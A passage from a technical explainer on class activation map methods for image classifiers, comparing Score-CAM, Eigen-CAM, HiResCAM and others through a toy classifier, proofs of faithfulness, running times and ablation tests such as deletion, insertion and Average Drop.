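*Shapley values*, from game theory, were designed to divide a total fairly in such cases. The method starts with every channel at zero, switches the channels on one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the output. A channel's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the example, whichever channel comes first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The values always add up to the change in the output from all channels off to all on.

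*LIFT-CAM* (Jung, 2021) describes the class score as a linear function of on-off variables, one for each channel, and uses Shapley values as the channel weights. Computing them exactly would require the score for every combination of channels, or about 10¹⁵⁴ runs for 512 channels. LIFT-CAM instead approximates them for all channels in one backward pass with DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference state back through the network in place of gradients. In the saturated example at the start, the activation is 2 above its reference of zero and the output is 1 above its own reference. DeepLIFT therefore uses a ratio of 1/2 where the gradient is 0, and attributes the full output difference of 1 to the activation.

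ShapleyCAM approximates Shapley values with a second-order Taylor expansion, which treats the output as a quadratic function of the activations. For such a function, the Shapley value of a single activation A_i is

$$\phi_i = A_i \left( g_i - \frac{1}{2} \sum_j H_{ij} A_j \right)$$

where g_i is the gradient and H_ij are the second derivatives. ShapleyCAM averages the bracket over each channel, as Grad-CAM averages the gradient. The correction needs some curvature to work with. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the second derivatives of the raw class score are zero, and the formula reduces to Grad-CAM unless the output includes something curved, such as softmax.

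Both methods still rely on a backward pass, and Eshghi and colleagues group them with the gradient-based methods. Dividing credit more fairly between channels also doesn't solve the problem of position. Because the small classifier is linear, the two channels get credits of 4 and 2 regardless of the order in which they are considered. LIFT-CAM uses these credits as weights and produces the Ablation-CAM map at a different scale. ShapleyCAM, applied to the raw score, produces the Grad-CAM map. The maps differ because LIFT-CAM weights a channel by its whole contribution, while ShapleyCAM's weight is closer to a contribution per unit of activation.

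### Masking the image

Score-CAM hides parts of the image and leaves the inside of the network alone. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and store the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and scale its values to between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by each enlarged map, so that only the places where the channel is active stay bright.
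4. Run every masked image through the whole network, and subtract the class score of a reference image from each result.
5. Apply softmax across the channels to turn the results into weights that add up to 1.
6. Add up the weighted feature maps and apply ReLU.

With X for the image, H_k for the scaled map of channel k and X_b for the reference image, the weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{e^{\,s_c(X \circ H_k) - s_c(X_b)}}{\sum_m e^{\,s_c(X \circ H_m) - s_c(X_b)}}$$

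Each channel requires a full run of the network. According to *Cluster-CAM*, one of several attempts to reduce this computation, gradient-free methods need hundreds or even thousands of runs.

Subtracting the reference score before the softmax does not change the weights, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so a channel whose region lowers the class score still adds to the map. Its exponential exaggerates differences between scores. If one masked image scores 5 points above another, its channel gets about 148 times the weight.

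Wang and colleagues introduced the softmax step because scores from separate runs vary widely in size. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" highlighted both animals without softmax and only the cat with it. Softmax helps tell classes apart by letting a few channels dominate, but the weights no longer measure contributions to the score.

Score-CAM needs an image, which the small classifier does not have, so we assume that each cell depends only on its own quarter of a picture and that dimming a quarter weakens its activations in proportion. Scaled to between 0 and 1, channel 1 is [0.5 0 / 0 1], and the image masked with it scores 4 × 0.5 = 2. Channel 2 is [0 1 / 0.33 0], and its masked image scores 3 − 0.33 = 2.67. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.34 and 0.66, and the map is [0.34 1.98 / 0.66 0.68]. The brightest cell is now one that the classifier uses, but the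 top left cell, which contributed most to the score, is the darkest, below both the ignored cell and the cell that lowered the score.

### Searching for the best mask

Score-CAM tests each channel's mask separately, although the final map combines them all. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) optimises the combination directly. It starts with initial channel weights, adds up the weighted feature maps, enlarges and scales the result, and multiplies the image by it. It then adjusts the weights to raise the class score of the masked image, and repeats. The network stays fixed, and the search starts again for each image.

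Each step takes one forward pass and, with the usual optimisers, one backward pass, so the amount of computation depends on the number of steps, not the number of channels. Opti-CAM uses gradients, but only to guide the search. The final weights depend on how the network responds to a heavily masked image, so saturation on the original image does not directly distort them.

The weakness of this search is that its objective does not penalize a map for highlighting regions that the classifier ignores. Under the same assumption about quarters of a picture, the best weights for the small classifier are 0.6 and 0.4, if they add up to 1. The map is [0.6 1.2 / 0.4 1.2], and the ignored bottom right cell ties for brightest because keeping that quarter visible does not lower the score. A mask that left the whole image visible would explain nothing, but it would score 6, compared with 4 for this one.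 The limited set of shapes that the feature maps can form prevents that outcome.

Score-CAM and Opti-CAM also have an advantage in tests that evaluate maps using the model's scores for masked images, because they compute their weights from much the same measure.

### Keeping one position at a time

The methods so far give each channel a single weight, but ReciproCAM uses no channel weights. Byun and Lee store the feature maps, keep the activations of all channels at one position, set every other position to zero and run the later layers. The resulting class probability becomes the activation map's value at that position. This takes one partial run per position, or 49 for a 7 × 7 grid. They also tried keeping a small neighbourhood around each position, with weights that fall off from the centre, and found little difference in their main measure of map quality.

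If ReciproCAM recorded class scores, its map for the small classifier would be [4 3 / −1 0]. This is the same as the HiResCAM map and gives the correct contribution of every cell. For a network with global average pooling and no bias, ReciproCAM's map would then be the original class activation map divided by the number of cells.

The published method, however, records probabilities and then rescales them so that the lowest cell becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose the small classifier has a second class whose score is always 0. The four probabilities are then 0.98, 0.95, 0.27 and 0.50, and the finished map is [1 0.96 / 0 0.32]. The cell with no effect on the score appears at about a third of full brightness because it ranks above the cell with negative evidence. The map orders the cells correctly, but a viewer cannot tell which of them had no effect.

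When a network has several nonlinear layers after the feature maps, a cell may matter only in combination with its neighbours. For example, a wheel may count as evidence for "train" only when it is beside a rail. Keeping one position at a time breaks up all such combinations. It also gives the later layers a pattern of activations unlike any they were trained on.

Byun and Lee compared maps for a photograph of spoonbills and mallards that ResNet-50 labelled "pelican". ReciproCAM and Grad-CAM highlighted a beak, while Score-CAM was brightest on the surface of the lake, which Byun and Lee regard as incorrect information. It is impossible to tell from the photograph alone which map is faithful. The beak is the more convincing answer, but pelicans often appear on water, so the lake may have raised the score.

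### Ignoring the class

Eigen-CAM involves no class at all. It arranges the activations of a layer in a matrix A with one row for each cell and one column for each channel, and finds the combination of channels with the largest total squared activation:

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\| = 1} \| A v \|^2, \qquad L = A v$$

The vector v is the first principal component, and its entries are the channel weights. The method needs one forward pass and no backward pass.

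In the small classifier, the squared activations add up to 5 in channel 1 and 10 in channel 2, and the two channels are never active in the same cell. The first component is therefore channel 2 alone, and the map is [0 3 / 1 0]. The top left cell, the largest contributor, gets 0. The map would be the same for any other class, and the same again if someone replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. (This is the version without centring. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts each channel's mean, which here would make the top left cell negative.)

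An Eigen-CAM map can still highlight an object if that object activates the layer most strongly. The results of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that it often does not. On photographs, the median Eigen-CAM map was 1.02 times as concentrated on the marked object as a uniform map. On brain scans the figure was 0.56, so the typical map was weaker on the tumour than elsewhere.

The sign of v may be part of the problem. If v is a solution, so is −v, and which one is returned depends on the software. The wrong sign negates the map, so ReLU keeps the values it should have removed. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran Eigen-CAM without correcting the sign, as in its original formulation. When they took channel weights from a similar decomposition of the gradients, the software returned the wrong sign on every brain scan. Correcting the sign raised the concentration on the tumour from 0.02 to 1.87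 times that of a uniform map.

### What the maps cost

The table lists the computation required for a layer with C channels and H × W cells, and the maps for the small classifier. The Score-CAM and Opti-CAM maps depend on the assumption about quarters of a picture, and the ReciproCAM map is shown before softmax and rescaling.

| Method | Work after the first forward run | Map | Brightest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
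| Ablation-CAM | C runs of the later layers | [0.67 1 / 0.33 1.33] | Bottom right |
| LIFT-CAM | One backward pass | [4 6 / 2 8] | Bottom right |
| Score-CAM | C full runs | [0.34 1.98 / 0.66 0.68] | Top right |
| Opti-CAM | A forward and a backward run per step | [0.6 1.2 / 0.4 1.2] | Top right and bottom right |
| ReciproCAM | H × W runs of the later layers | [4 3 / −1 0] | Top left |
| Eigen-CAM | One matrix decomposition | [0 3 / 1 0] | Top right |

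Two studies measured how long these methods take. Byun and Lee averaged times over 1,000 images on ResNet-50 with an Nvidia RTX 3090, a fast consumer graphics card. In 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues averaged times over 30 images on EfficientNet-B1 with an Nvidia T4, a slower card common in data centres. Times are in milliseconds per image.

| Method | Byun and Lee | Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues |
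|---|---|---|
| ReciproCAM | 13.8 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 16.0 | 916 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 16.2 | 922 |
| LayerCAM | – | 916 |
| Eigen-CAM | – | 4,025 |
| Score-CAM | 2,040 | 7,496 |

Score-CAM took 127 times as long as Grad-CAM in the first test but only 8 times as long in the second. This difference is probably due more to the software than to the methods. Averaged over the channels of each network's last layer, Score-CAM took about 1 millisecond per masked image in the first test and 6 in the second. Grad-CAM, which needs one forward and one backward run, took 57 times as long in the second test as in the first. Most of its 916 milliseconds in the second test must therefore be fixed overhead, which makes Score-CAM look less slow by comparison.

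Eigen-CAM's time is also misleading. It needs no backward pass, so it should be among the fastest methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that their code decomposes a matrix with a row and a column for every channel, and that decomposing the much smaller matrix of cells by channels would take less computation.

ReciproCAM's speed comes from both the method and the layer it is applied to. In ResNet-50, only pooling and one linear layer follow the last feature maps, so 49 extra runs from there take almost no computation. At an early layer with 56 × 56 cells, ReciproCAM would need 3,136 runs through most of the network, while Ablation-CAM would need 256, one for each channel.

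Two seconds is a tolerable wait for a single image, but the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take about 28 hours with Score-CAM on the faster card, compared with 13 minutes for Grad-CAM. Running time also affects which methods researchers compare. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left Score-CAM out of their main comparison because it was too slow, so their results on brain scans and photographs don't show how well it would have done.

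## What can be proved about the maps

The small classifier is simple enough that each map can be checked by hand. For some real networks, the maps can be checked for every image at once using algebra, but each result holds only under certain conditions on the network, the layer and the score.

### One linear layer after the feature maps

Suppose a network passes its last feature maps straight to a single linear layer that has its own weight for every cell. Write W^k_ij for the weight that class c gives to channel k at row i and column j, and b_c for the bias. The class score is

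$$s_c = \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k W_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k \right) + b_c$$

The gradient of the score with respect to channel k's activation at cell (i, j) is W^k_ij. HiResCAM multiplies each gradient by the activation at the same cell and sums over the channels. Draelos and Carin prove that this gives exactly the cell's contribution to the score, so the cells of the map plus the bias add up to the score.

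Grad-CAM averages its weights across cells, so the sums it produces are not part of the score's calculation. A sum can therefore be high at a cell whose own weights are all zero.

The proof applies to the last convolutional layer, the raw class score and the map before ReLU and scaling. Each value in the map is a net amount, so if one channel adds 5 at a cell and another subtracts 5, the map has a zero there even though both channels contributed to the class score.

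Draelos and Carin compare the map to a linear regression, in which each input's share of the prediction is its coefficient times its value. These shares depend on which value is treated as zero. The top left cell of the small classifier contributes 4 × 1 = 4 compared with an inactive channel. If the channel's usual activation there were 1.5, the same cell would contribute 4 × (1 − 1.5) = −2 compared with a typical image. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of dividing a prediction among its inputs depends on choices like this.

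### Pooling removes the difference

With global average pooling, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both reduce to the original class activation map, up to a constant, so the proof for HiResCAM also applies to Grad-CAM. Standard ResNets and DenseNets use this pooling, so the averaging error cannot occur when Grad-CAM is applied to their last layer.

This holds only for the feature maps that enter the pooling. In a ResNet, the output of the last convolution goes through a normalisation, an addition and a ReLU before the pooling. The ReLU blocks the gradient at some cells and not at others, so using the convolution's output instead reintroduces the error.

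Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested EfficientNets, which also end in global average pooling, but they took the feature maps from before the final Swish function. As a result, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave different maps of the brain scans. The two methods would have agreed if the feature maps had come from after the Swish function.

### The distance between Grad-CAM and the cells used

Draelos and Carin had to alter their networks to measure the error. They took the pretrained convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, added a convolutional layer with 512 channels and a single linear layer, and left out the pooling. After training on 7,087 PASCAL VOC images, they computed maps for the 1,449 validation images. They then measured the Euclidean distance between each map and the true contributions, which are known from the proof. The table gives the mean distance for eight of the 20 classes.

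| Class | Altered DenseNet-121 | Altered ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 |
| Bird | 2.76 | 2.69 |
| Cat | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 |
| Train | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Potted plant | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The average over all 20 classes is 1.19 for the DenseNet and 1.31 for the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance is 0 throughout, which follows from the proof and is not an experimental finding.

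The distances confirm that the error occurs in trained networks for every class. Their size is harder to interpret because Draelos and Carin do not say whether they first scaled the maps to a common range. If they did not, a class with high scores would have larger distances simply because its maps contain larger numbers. The table is therefore poor evidence that Grad-CAM is four times worse for airplanes than for sofas.

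The error can change what a reader concludes about a network. Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. They chose these examples, so the scans don't show how often this happens.

### Several layers after the feature maps

Neither method has a guarantee for networks like VGG, or for any network when the user takes the maps from an earlier layer.

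Even then, if no change to a cell can affect the score, the gradient there is zero, and so is the HiResCAM map. But HiResCAM can overstate how much a cell contributes. Suppose the wheel channel has an activation a in one cell, the rail channel has an activation b in the next, and later layers compute the score as ReLU(a + b − 3). With a = b = 2, the score is 1 and both gradients are 1. HiResCAM gives each cell a value of 2, for a total of 4, although removing either cell would lower the score by only 1. Saturation causes the opposite error, leaving a cell blank even though the network used it.

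*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* proposes a remedy based on *integrated gradients*. The method starts from blank feature maps, scales them up linearly to their real values, and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each average by the activation. In the wheel and rail example, the gradient is 0 until the maps reach three quarters of their real values and 1 after that. The average is 0.25, so each cell gets 0.5 and the two add up to the score.

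With this method, the cells always add up to the difference between the real score and the score for blank maps, however many layers follow. It also satisfies the dummy axiom. However, it requires computing gradients at many points instead of one, and the result depends on the starting point and the path. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin instead recommend choosing a network with only one linear layer after its feature maps.

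### Grad-CAM in a region the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied what Grad-CAM does in a part of the image that cannot affect the score. Their theorem concerns a very simple network that passes a greyscale image through one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small block) and one linear layer. They set the linear weights for the lower half of the pooled maps to zero, so the network cannot use the lower half of the image, apart from a strip next to the upper half. The filter values and the remaining weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², as they might be before training.

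If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \ge \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \, \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m_{ij} \rVert$$

The feature maps have h × w cells before pooling and h′ × w′ after it. The last factor is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch beneath the cell. Only this factor depends on position, and it is positive unless the patch is completely black. A patch in the hidden half therefore has the same lower bound as an equally bright patch in the visible half.

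Each channel's weight is an average of random numbers, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. The weighted sum of the channels at any cell is therefore also equally likely to be negative or positive, whether or not that cell affects the network's output. ReLU keeps the positive sums and replaces the negative ones with zero, which makes the average over many random networks positive. Without ReLU, the average would be zero everywhere. HiResCAM gives cells that don't affect the output a value of zero in every such network, because their gradients are zero.

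The requirement of more than 20 filters comes from an inequality that simplifies the final formula. The exact expression earlier in the proof is positive for any number of filters.

The theorem applies to a network with random weights, not to the trained classifiers people want to explain. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point to research showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, and they found the same fault in a trained network with a masked region. They also defend the single linear layer as the usual design since ResNet, but ResNet pools its feature maps before that layer, which weakens the defence. Each channel then has one weight for the whole grid, so half of the grid cannot be cut off in this way.

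### Averaging as a projection

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe the loss from averaging in geometric terms. They put the gradients in a matrix G with one row for each cell and one column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces every column by its mean, repeated in each row. This is a *projection* onto a flat spatial pattern, which keeps the part of each column that is the same everywhere and discards the rest. For the small classifier, with the rows running from top left to bottom right,

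$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The error is again the square root of the summed squared differences, here √14 or about 3.74.

They compare this with the best rank-one approximation, in which all channels share one spatial pattern of any shape, and prove that Grad-CAM's error is never smaller. In the small classifier, the best shared pattern picks out only the top left cell and has an error of √2 (about 1.41). The two errors are equal only if a flat pattern is the best one, as it is under global average pooling.

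Grad-CAM has the smallest error of all methods that use one weight per channel, because the mean is the single number closest to a list of numbers in squared distance. The abstract's stronger claim that Grad-CAM has a larger error than *any* rank-one estimate is therefore false. XGrad-CAM is a counterexample, since its weights also form a rank-one matrix and their error in the small classifier is 3.93.

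The error matters because it limits how far the map can depart from the score when activations change. For a small change ΔA, the score changes by about ⟨G, ΔA⟩, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the weights W stay fixed, the total of the map changes by ⟨W, ΔA⟩. The two changes satisfy

$$\left| \langle G, \Delta A \rangle - \langle W, \Delta A \rangle \right| \le \lVert G - W \rVert \, \lVert \Delta A \rVert$$

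This statement concerns the total of the map before ReLU and does not establish whether the right cells are bright. For the small classifier, the best rank-one weights give the map [4 0 / 0 0], which omits the top right cell even though that cell contributes half the score.

The bound also uses the gradients as the reference for measuring error. HiResCAM uses the gradients themselves as weights, so its error is zero at any layer of any network, even a saturated one where the gradients are zero and the map is blank. A map with a small error therefore agrees with the gradients, but it is faithful only to the extent that they are.

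A smaller error also doesn't mean better localisation, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge. The five strongest patterns in the gradients accounted for only 63–69% of the gradients' summed squares. Yet on the brain scans, single-layer maps built from a few such patterns were 2.19 times as concentrated on the tumour as a uniform map, compared with 2.02 times for HiResCAM, which has zero error.

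### Maps that add up to the score

Fu and colleagues set two axioms for XGrad-CAM, and both constrain only totals. Conservation fixes the sum of the whole map, and sensitivity fixes each channel's share of that sum. In the small classifier, the shares must be 4 and 2. The XGrad-CAM map [1.33 1.50 / 0.50 2.67] meets both axioms, but its brightest cell is the one the classifier does not use.

The HiResCAM map [4 3 / −1 0] has the same totals. A map that put channel 1's 4 points at the bottom right and channel 2's 2 points at the bottom left, [0 0 / 2 4], would too. The axioms allow this second map, which gives all the credit to a cell with no effect and a cell that lowered the score, because they do not determine where the credit goes.

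The axioms are even less helpful for methods with one weight per channel. Sensitivity determines every weight in these methods, so the XGrad-CAM map is the only map of this form that satisfies it. Any such method that satisfies sensitivity therefore has to highlight the ignored cell in this example.

With several later layers, the sensitivity and conservation axioms can contradict each other. In the wheel and rail example, removing either channel lowers the score from 1 to 0. Sensitivity therefore requires a share of 1 for each channel, or 2 in total, while conservation requires a total of 1, so no map can satisfy both. XGrad-CAM gives each channel 2 and satisfies neither, because its formula treats the network as linear around the image and leaves out the bias. In general, XGrad-CAM meets its axioms only approximately.

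### From cells to pixels

All of these results are about cells, but the finished picture is made of pixels. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the image and took the bright areas as the relevant regions, and no proof covers that step.

The part of an image that can influence a cell is its *receptive field*. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a network with L layers. If layer l has filters k_l cells wide that move s_l cells at a time, the width in pixels is

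$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Two layers whose filters are three cells wide and move two cells at a time give a receptive field of 1 + 2 + 2 × 2 = 7 pixels, although neighbouring cells are only 4 pixels apart. Deep networks have far wider fields: the documentation of the accompanying software, *receptive field*, lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. In ResNet-50, the leftmost cell's field ends at pixel 243, beyond the right edge of a 224-pixel image, and the rightmost cell's field extends past the left edge. Every cell of the 7 × 7 map can therefore depend on every pixel.

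In practice, the pixels near the centre of the field matter most. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that a pixel's influence follows a bell-shaped curve across the field and is concentrated in a fraction of it. This helps explain why enlarged maps often highlight sensible places. Draelos and Carin accept the enlargement, arguing that typical networks preserve spatial relationships.

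That is a tendency, however, and reveals little about a particular prediction. A cell over the rails may be active partly because the carriage above them helps the network tell rails from a fence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that nothing guarantees a simple correspondence between cells and the pixels at the same position. In DeepLab, whose filters have gaps between the positions they read, a cell's receptive field resembles a checkerboard.

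*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) replaces the usual interpolation with a bell-shaped spread around each cell. This gives a more realistic idea of the area that affects each cell, but it cannot show which pixels in that area activated the cell.

The masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. They cut the connections from the bottom 9 of 14 rows of cells, and HiResCAM correctly gave those cells a value of zero. The enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image. But the cells in the upper rows also depend on pixels further down, so only the bottom 24% of the image had no effect on the score. The 37% in between could affect the score but still appeared blank.

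## Ablation tests on a trained model

The proofs cover only certain networks and layers, and none extends to pixels, but ablation tests work on any image classifier. The tester computes a map, hides parts of the image in the order of their map values, and records how the network's output changes. If hiding the brightest regions ruins the prediction and hiding the dimmest does not, the prediction depends on the regions the map highlights. Nobody has to mark the object in the image, so the tests do not rest on the assumption that the network uses it.

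### Pixel flipping

The earliest version, *pixel flipping*, was for images whose pixels take only two values. The tester reverses pixels one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and watches the class score fall. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended this to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. At each step they replaced a patch of 9 × 9 pixels with random values. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k replacements and f the class score, the result for one image is the *area over the perturbation curve*:

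$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

The final score is the average over all images, and higher is better. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, because the order of the irrelevant regions matters little. They repeated each run ten times to average out the effect of the random values.

They tested three kinds of pixel-level heatmap, but no activation maps, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. As a control, they also replaced patches in random order. On one dataset of scenes, heatmaps made from plain gradients did worst of the three kinds, and the control showed that they were also worse than random order.

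This order is called *most relevant first*. A tester can also remove the *least relevant first*, and if the map is good, the score then stays high for as long as possible.

### Deletion and insertion

Recent comparisons of activation maps mostly use two related tests from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). *Deletion* removes pixels from the brightest to the darkest until none are left, and plots the class probability p against the share of pixels removed. With n steps, the area under the curve is

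$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{del}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p(x^{(k-1)}) + p(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

A low area is good because it means the probability fell early. *Insertion* starts with all pixels hidden and restores them in the same order, so a high area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted pixels with a constant value but start insertion from a heavily blurred image, because a sharp-edged patch on a plain background can itself look like an object.

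The small two-channel classifier shows how deletion works, with cells in place of pixels and the raw score in place of the probability. Before ReLU, its HiResCAM map is [4 3 / −1 0]. Setting the cells to zero in the order top left, top right, bottom right, bottom left takes the score from 6 to 2, −1, −1 and then 0. The area is (3 + 2 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75, where the first and last scores count half.

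The Grad-CAM map is [1 0 / 0 2], so the test removes the bottom right cell first and the top left cell second. The other two cells tie. If the test removes the top right cell next, the scores are 6, 6, 2, −1 and 0, and the area is 2.5. The score stays the same at the first step because it does not depend on the cell that Grad-CAM ranks highest.

Breaking the tie the other way gives an area of 3.5, so Grad-CAM's two results average 3. The average over all possible orders of the four cells is also 3. In this example, the Grad-CAM map therefore ranks the cells no better than chance, although the first result of 2.5 looks like a modest success by itself.

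Inserting the cells in HiResCAM's order gives scores of 0, 4, 7, 7 and 6, and an area of 5.25. The deletion and insertion areas sum to 6, the full score, but only because this classifier adds up its cells independently. In the earlier example where a wheel and a rail count only together, the score is 1 with both cells and 0 with either one missing. The deletion and insertion areas are then both 0.25, whatever the order.

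*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) derives a more general rule that the insertion area is always 1 minus the deletion area if both tests use the same fill. This rule depends on the paper's deletion formula, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and measures how much the output has changed, so deletion passes through the same images as insertion, in reverse. When deletion starts with the highest-ranked pixels, the two tests use different images and can disagree.

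*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it in the early steps. It also argues that insertion favours spread-out maps, since these bring in useful secondary regions sooner. In its trial on 1,000 ImageNet images, coarser maps did better on insertion and sharper ones on deletion.

### Average Drop and Increase in Confidence

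Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced two simpler measures along with Grad-CAM++. They enlarge the map to the size of the image and multiply the two, so bright regions stay visible and dark ones turn black. The network then classifies this single masked image. With Y_i for the class probability on the full image i, O_i for the probability on its masked version and N for the number of images,

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

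$$\text{Increase in Confidence} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[ Y_i < O_i \right]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so Increase in Confidence is the percentage of images on which masking raised the probability. A good map has a low Average Drop and a high Increase in Confidence.

Average Drop divides by the probability on the full image. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is therefore a drop of 50%. Dividing by the probability on the masked image would make it 100%, so results are comparable only if they use the same denominator. (The original formula omits the division by N, but the text beside it says that the figure is an average over the dataset.)

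Deletion and insertion use only the order in which the map ranks the pixels, while Average Drop also depends on the map's values. The table gives both results for the small classifier. Average Drop needs an image, so its calculation assumes, as in the Score-CAM example, that each cell depends only on its own quarter of the picture. It uses raw scores and maps that have been passed through ReLU and divided by their maximum. Where the table lists two values for deletion, the map has a tie.

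| Map | Deletion area | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.75 | 0% |
| LayerCAM | 0.75 or 1 | 0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 2.75 | 28% |
| XGrad-CAM | 2.75 | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 2.5 or 3.5 | 67% |
| Eigen-CAM | 2.5 or 3.5 | 56% |
| Score-CAM | 3.25 | 44% |
| Random order, on average | 3 | – |

Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM rank the cells identically, so they get the same deletion score, but Grad-CAM++ has a much smaller drop because its map is brighter where the evidence is. Grad-CAM does only slightly worse than Grad-CAM++ on deletion, but its drop is more than twice as large because its map blacks out the top right cell, which supplies half the score. Masking the image with the HiResCAM map raises the score slightly, to 6.25, because the mask hides the cell that counted against the class. This would count as an increase in confidence.

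### What a good score establishes

A good deletion score shows that the network's output on altered images depends on the regions the map ranks highly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly describes the area over the perturbation curve as a test of whether the map's ranking matches the model's behaviour under the particular alterations used.

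Ablation tests can catch some maps that look convincing but are wrong. The toy train network relies mainly on the rails in the bottom row. Removing cells in the order of its original activation map gives a deletion area of 0.5. A map that highlighted the carriage in the top row would look better to most people, but removing those two cells first, from left to right, gives an area of 2. Removing cells in random order would give an average area of 1.5.

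The score is weaker evidence about the original photograph, because a half-deleted picture is unlike anything in the training data and the model's output may fall partly for that reason. Later tests such as ROAD and retraining try to reduce this problem. A deletion curve also does not test the size of the values in a map. If the brightest cell of the HiResCAM map had a value of 400 instead of 4, the curve would be the same.

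A single ranking also cannot describe every combination of regions. Suppose a carriage is the best evidence by itself, but a wheel and a rail together are better than any pair that includes the carriage. Then no ranking of the three is best at every step. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the highest insertion area also gives the best set of every size, provided that each best set contains the smaller ones. They then train a second network to produce maps with a high insertion area. Its success on that test is partly a result of this training, so results on other tests are more informative.

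Scores are comparable only within one network, because a better score on a different network may be due more to the network than to the map. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that Average Drop on ImageNet was lowest for ResNet-50, the most accurate of their three networks, and highest for AlexNet, the least accurate. Samek and colleagues found that the area over the curve tended to rise as a network became more accurate during training.

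### The original results

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set and on 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007. All results are percentages.

| Network and dataset | Average Drop, Grad-CAM | Average Drop, Grad-CAM++ | Increase, Grad-CAM | Increase, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 82.9 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
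| VGG-16, ImageNet | 46.6 | 36.8 | 13.4 | 17.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30.4 | 28.9 | 22.1 | 22.2 |
| AlexNet, VOC | 45.8 | 29.2 | 14.4 | 19.8 |
| VGG-16, VOC | 28.5 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-50, VOC | 20.9 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 19.5 |

Grad-CAM++ had a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM in all six comparisons. It did worse than Grad-CAM on Increase in Confidence in two of them and almost the same in a third. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless describe the VOC results as further support for Grad-CAM++'s superiority.

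Grad-CAM++ may have an advantage in this test because it was designed to cover more of the object, and a mask that leaves more of the picture visible usually lowers the score less. To check this, they kept the same share of pixels from both maps and varied that share. Grad-CAM++ did as well as Grad-CAM or better at every level. This is stronger evidence than the table, though they report it only as a graph for one network.

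In another experiment, they let negative gradients back into the Grad-CAM++ weights, and its Average Drop with VGG-16 on VOC rose from 19.5% to 32.4%, worse than Grad-CAM's. They conclude that positive gradients are critical to judging a channel's importance. But leaving out negative gradients also stops any channel from darkening the map, so the lower Average Drop could come simply from showing the network more of the image.

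Grad-CAM++'s lead in Average Drop was much larger on AlexNet than on ResNet-50, and so was Ablation-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM in the test described earlier.

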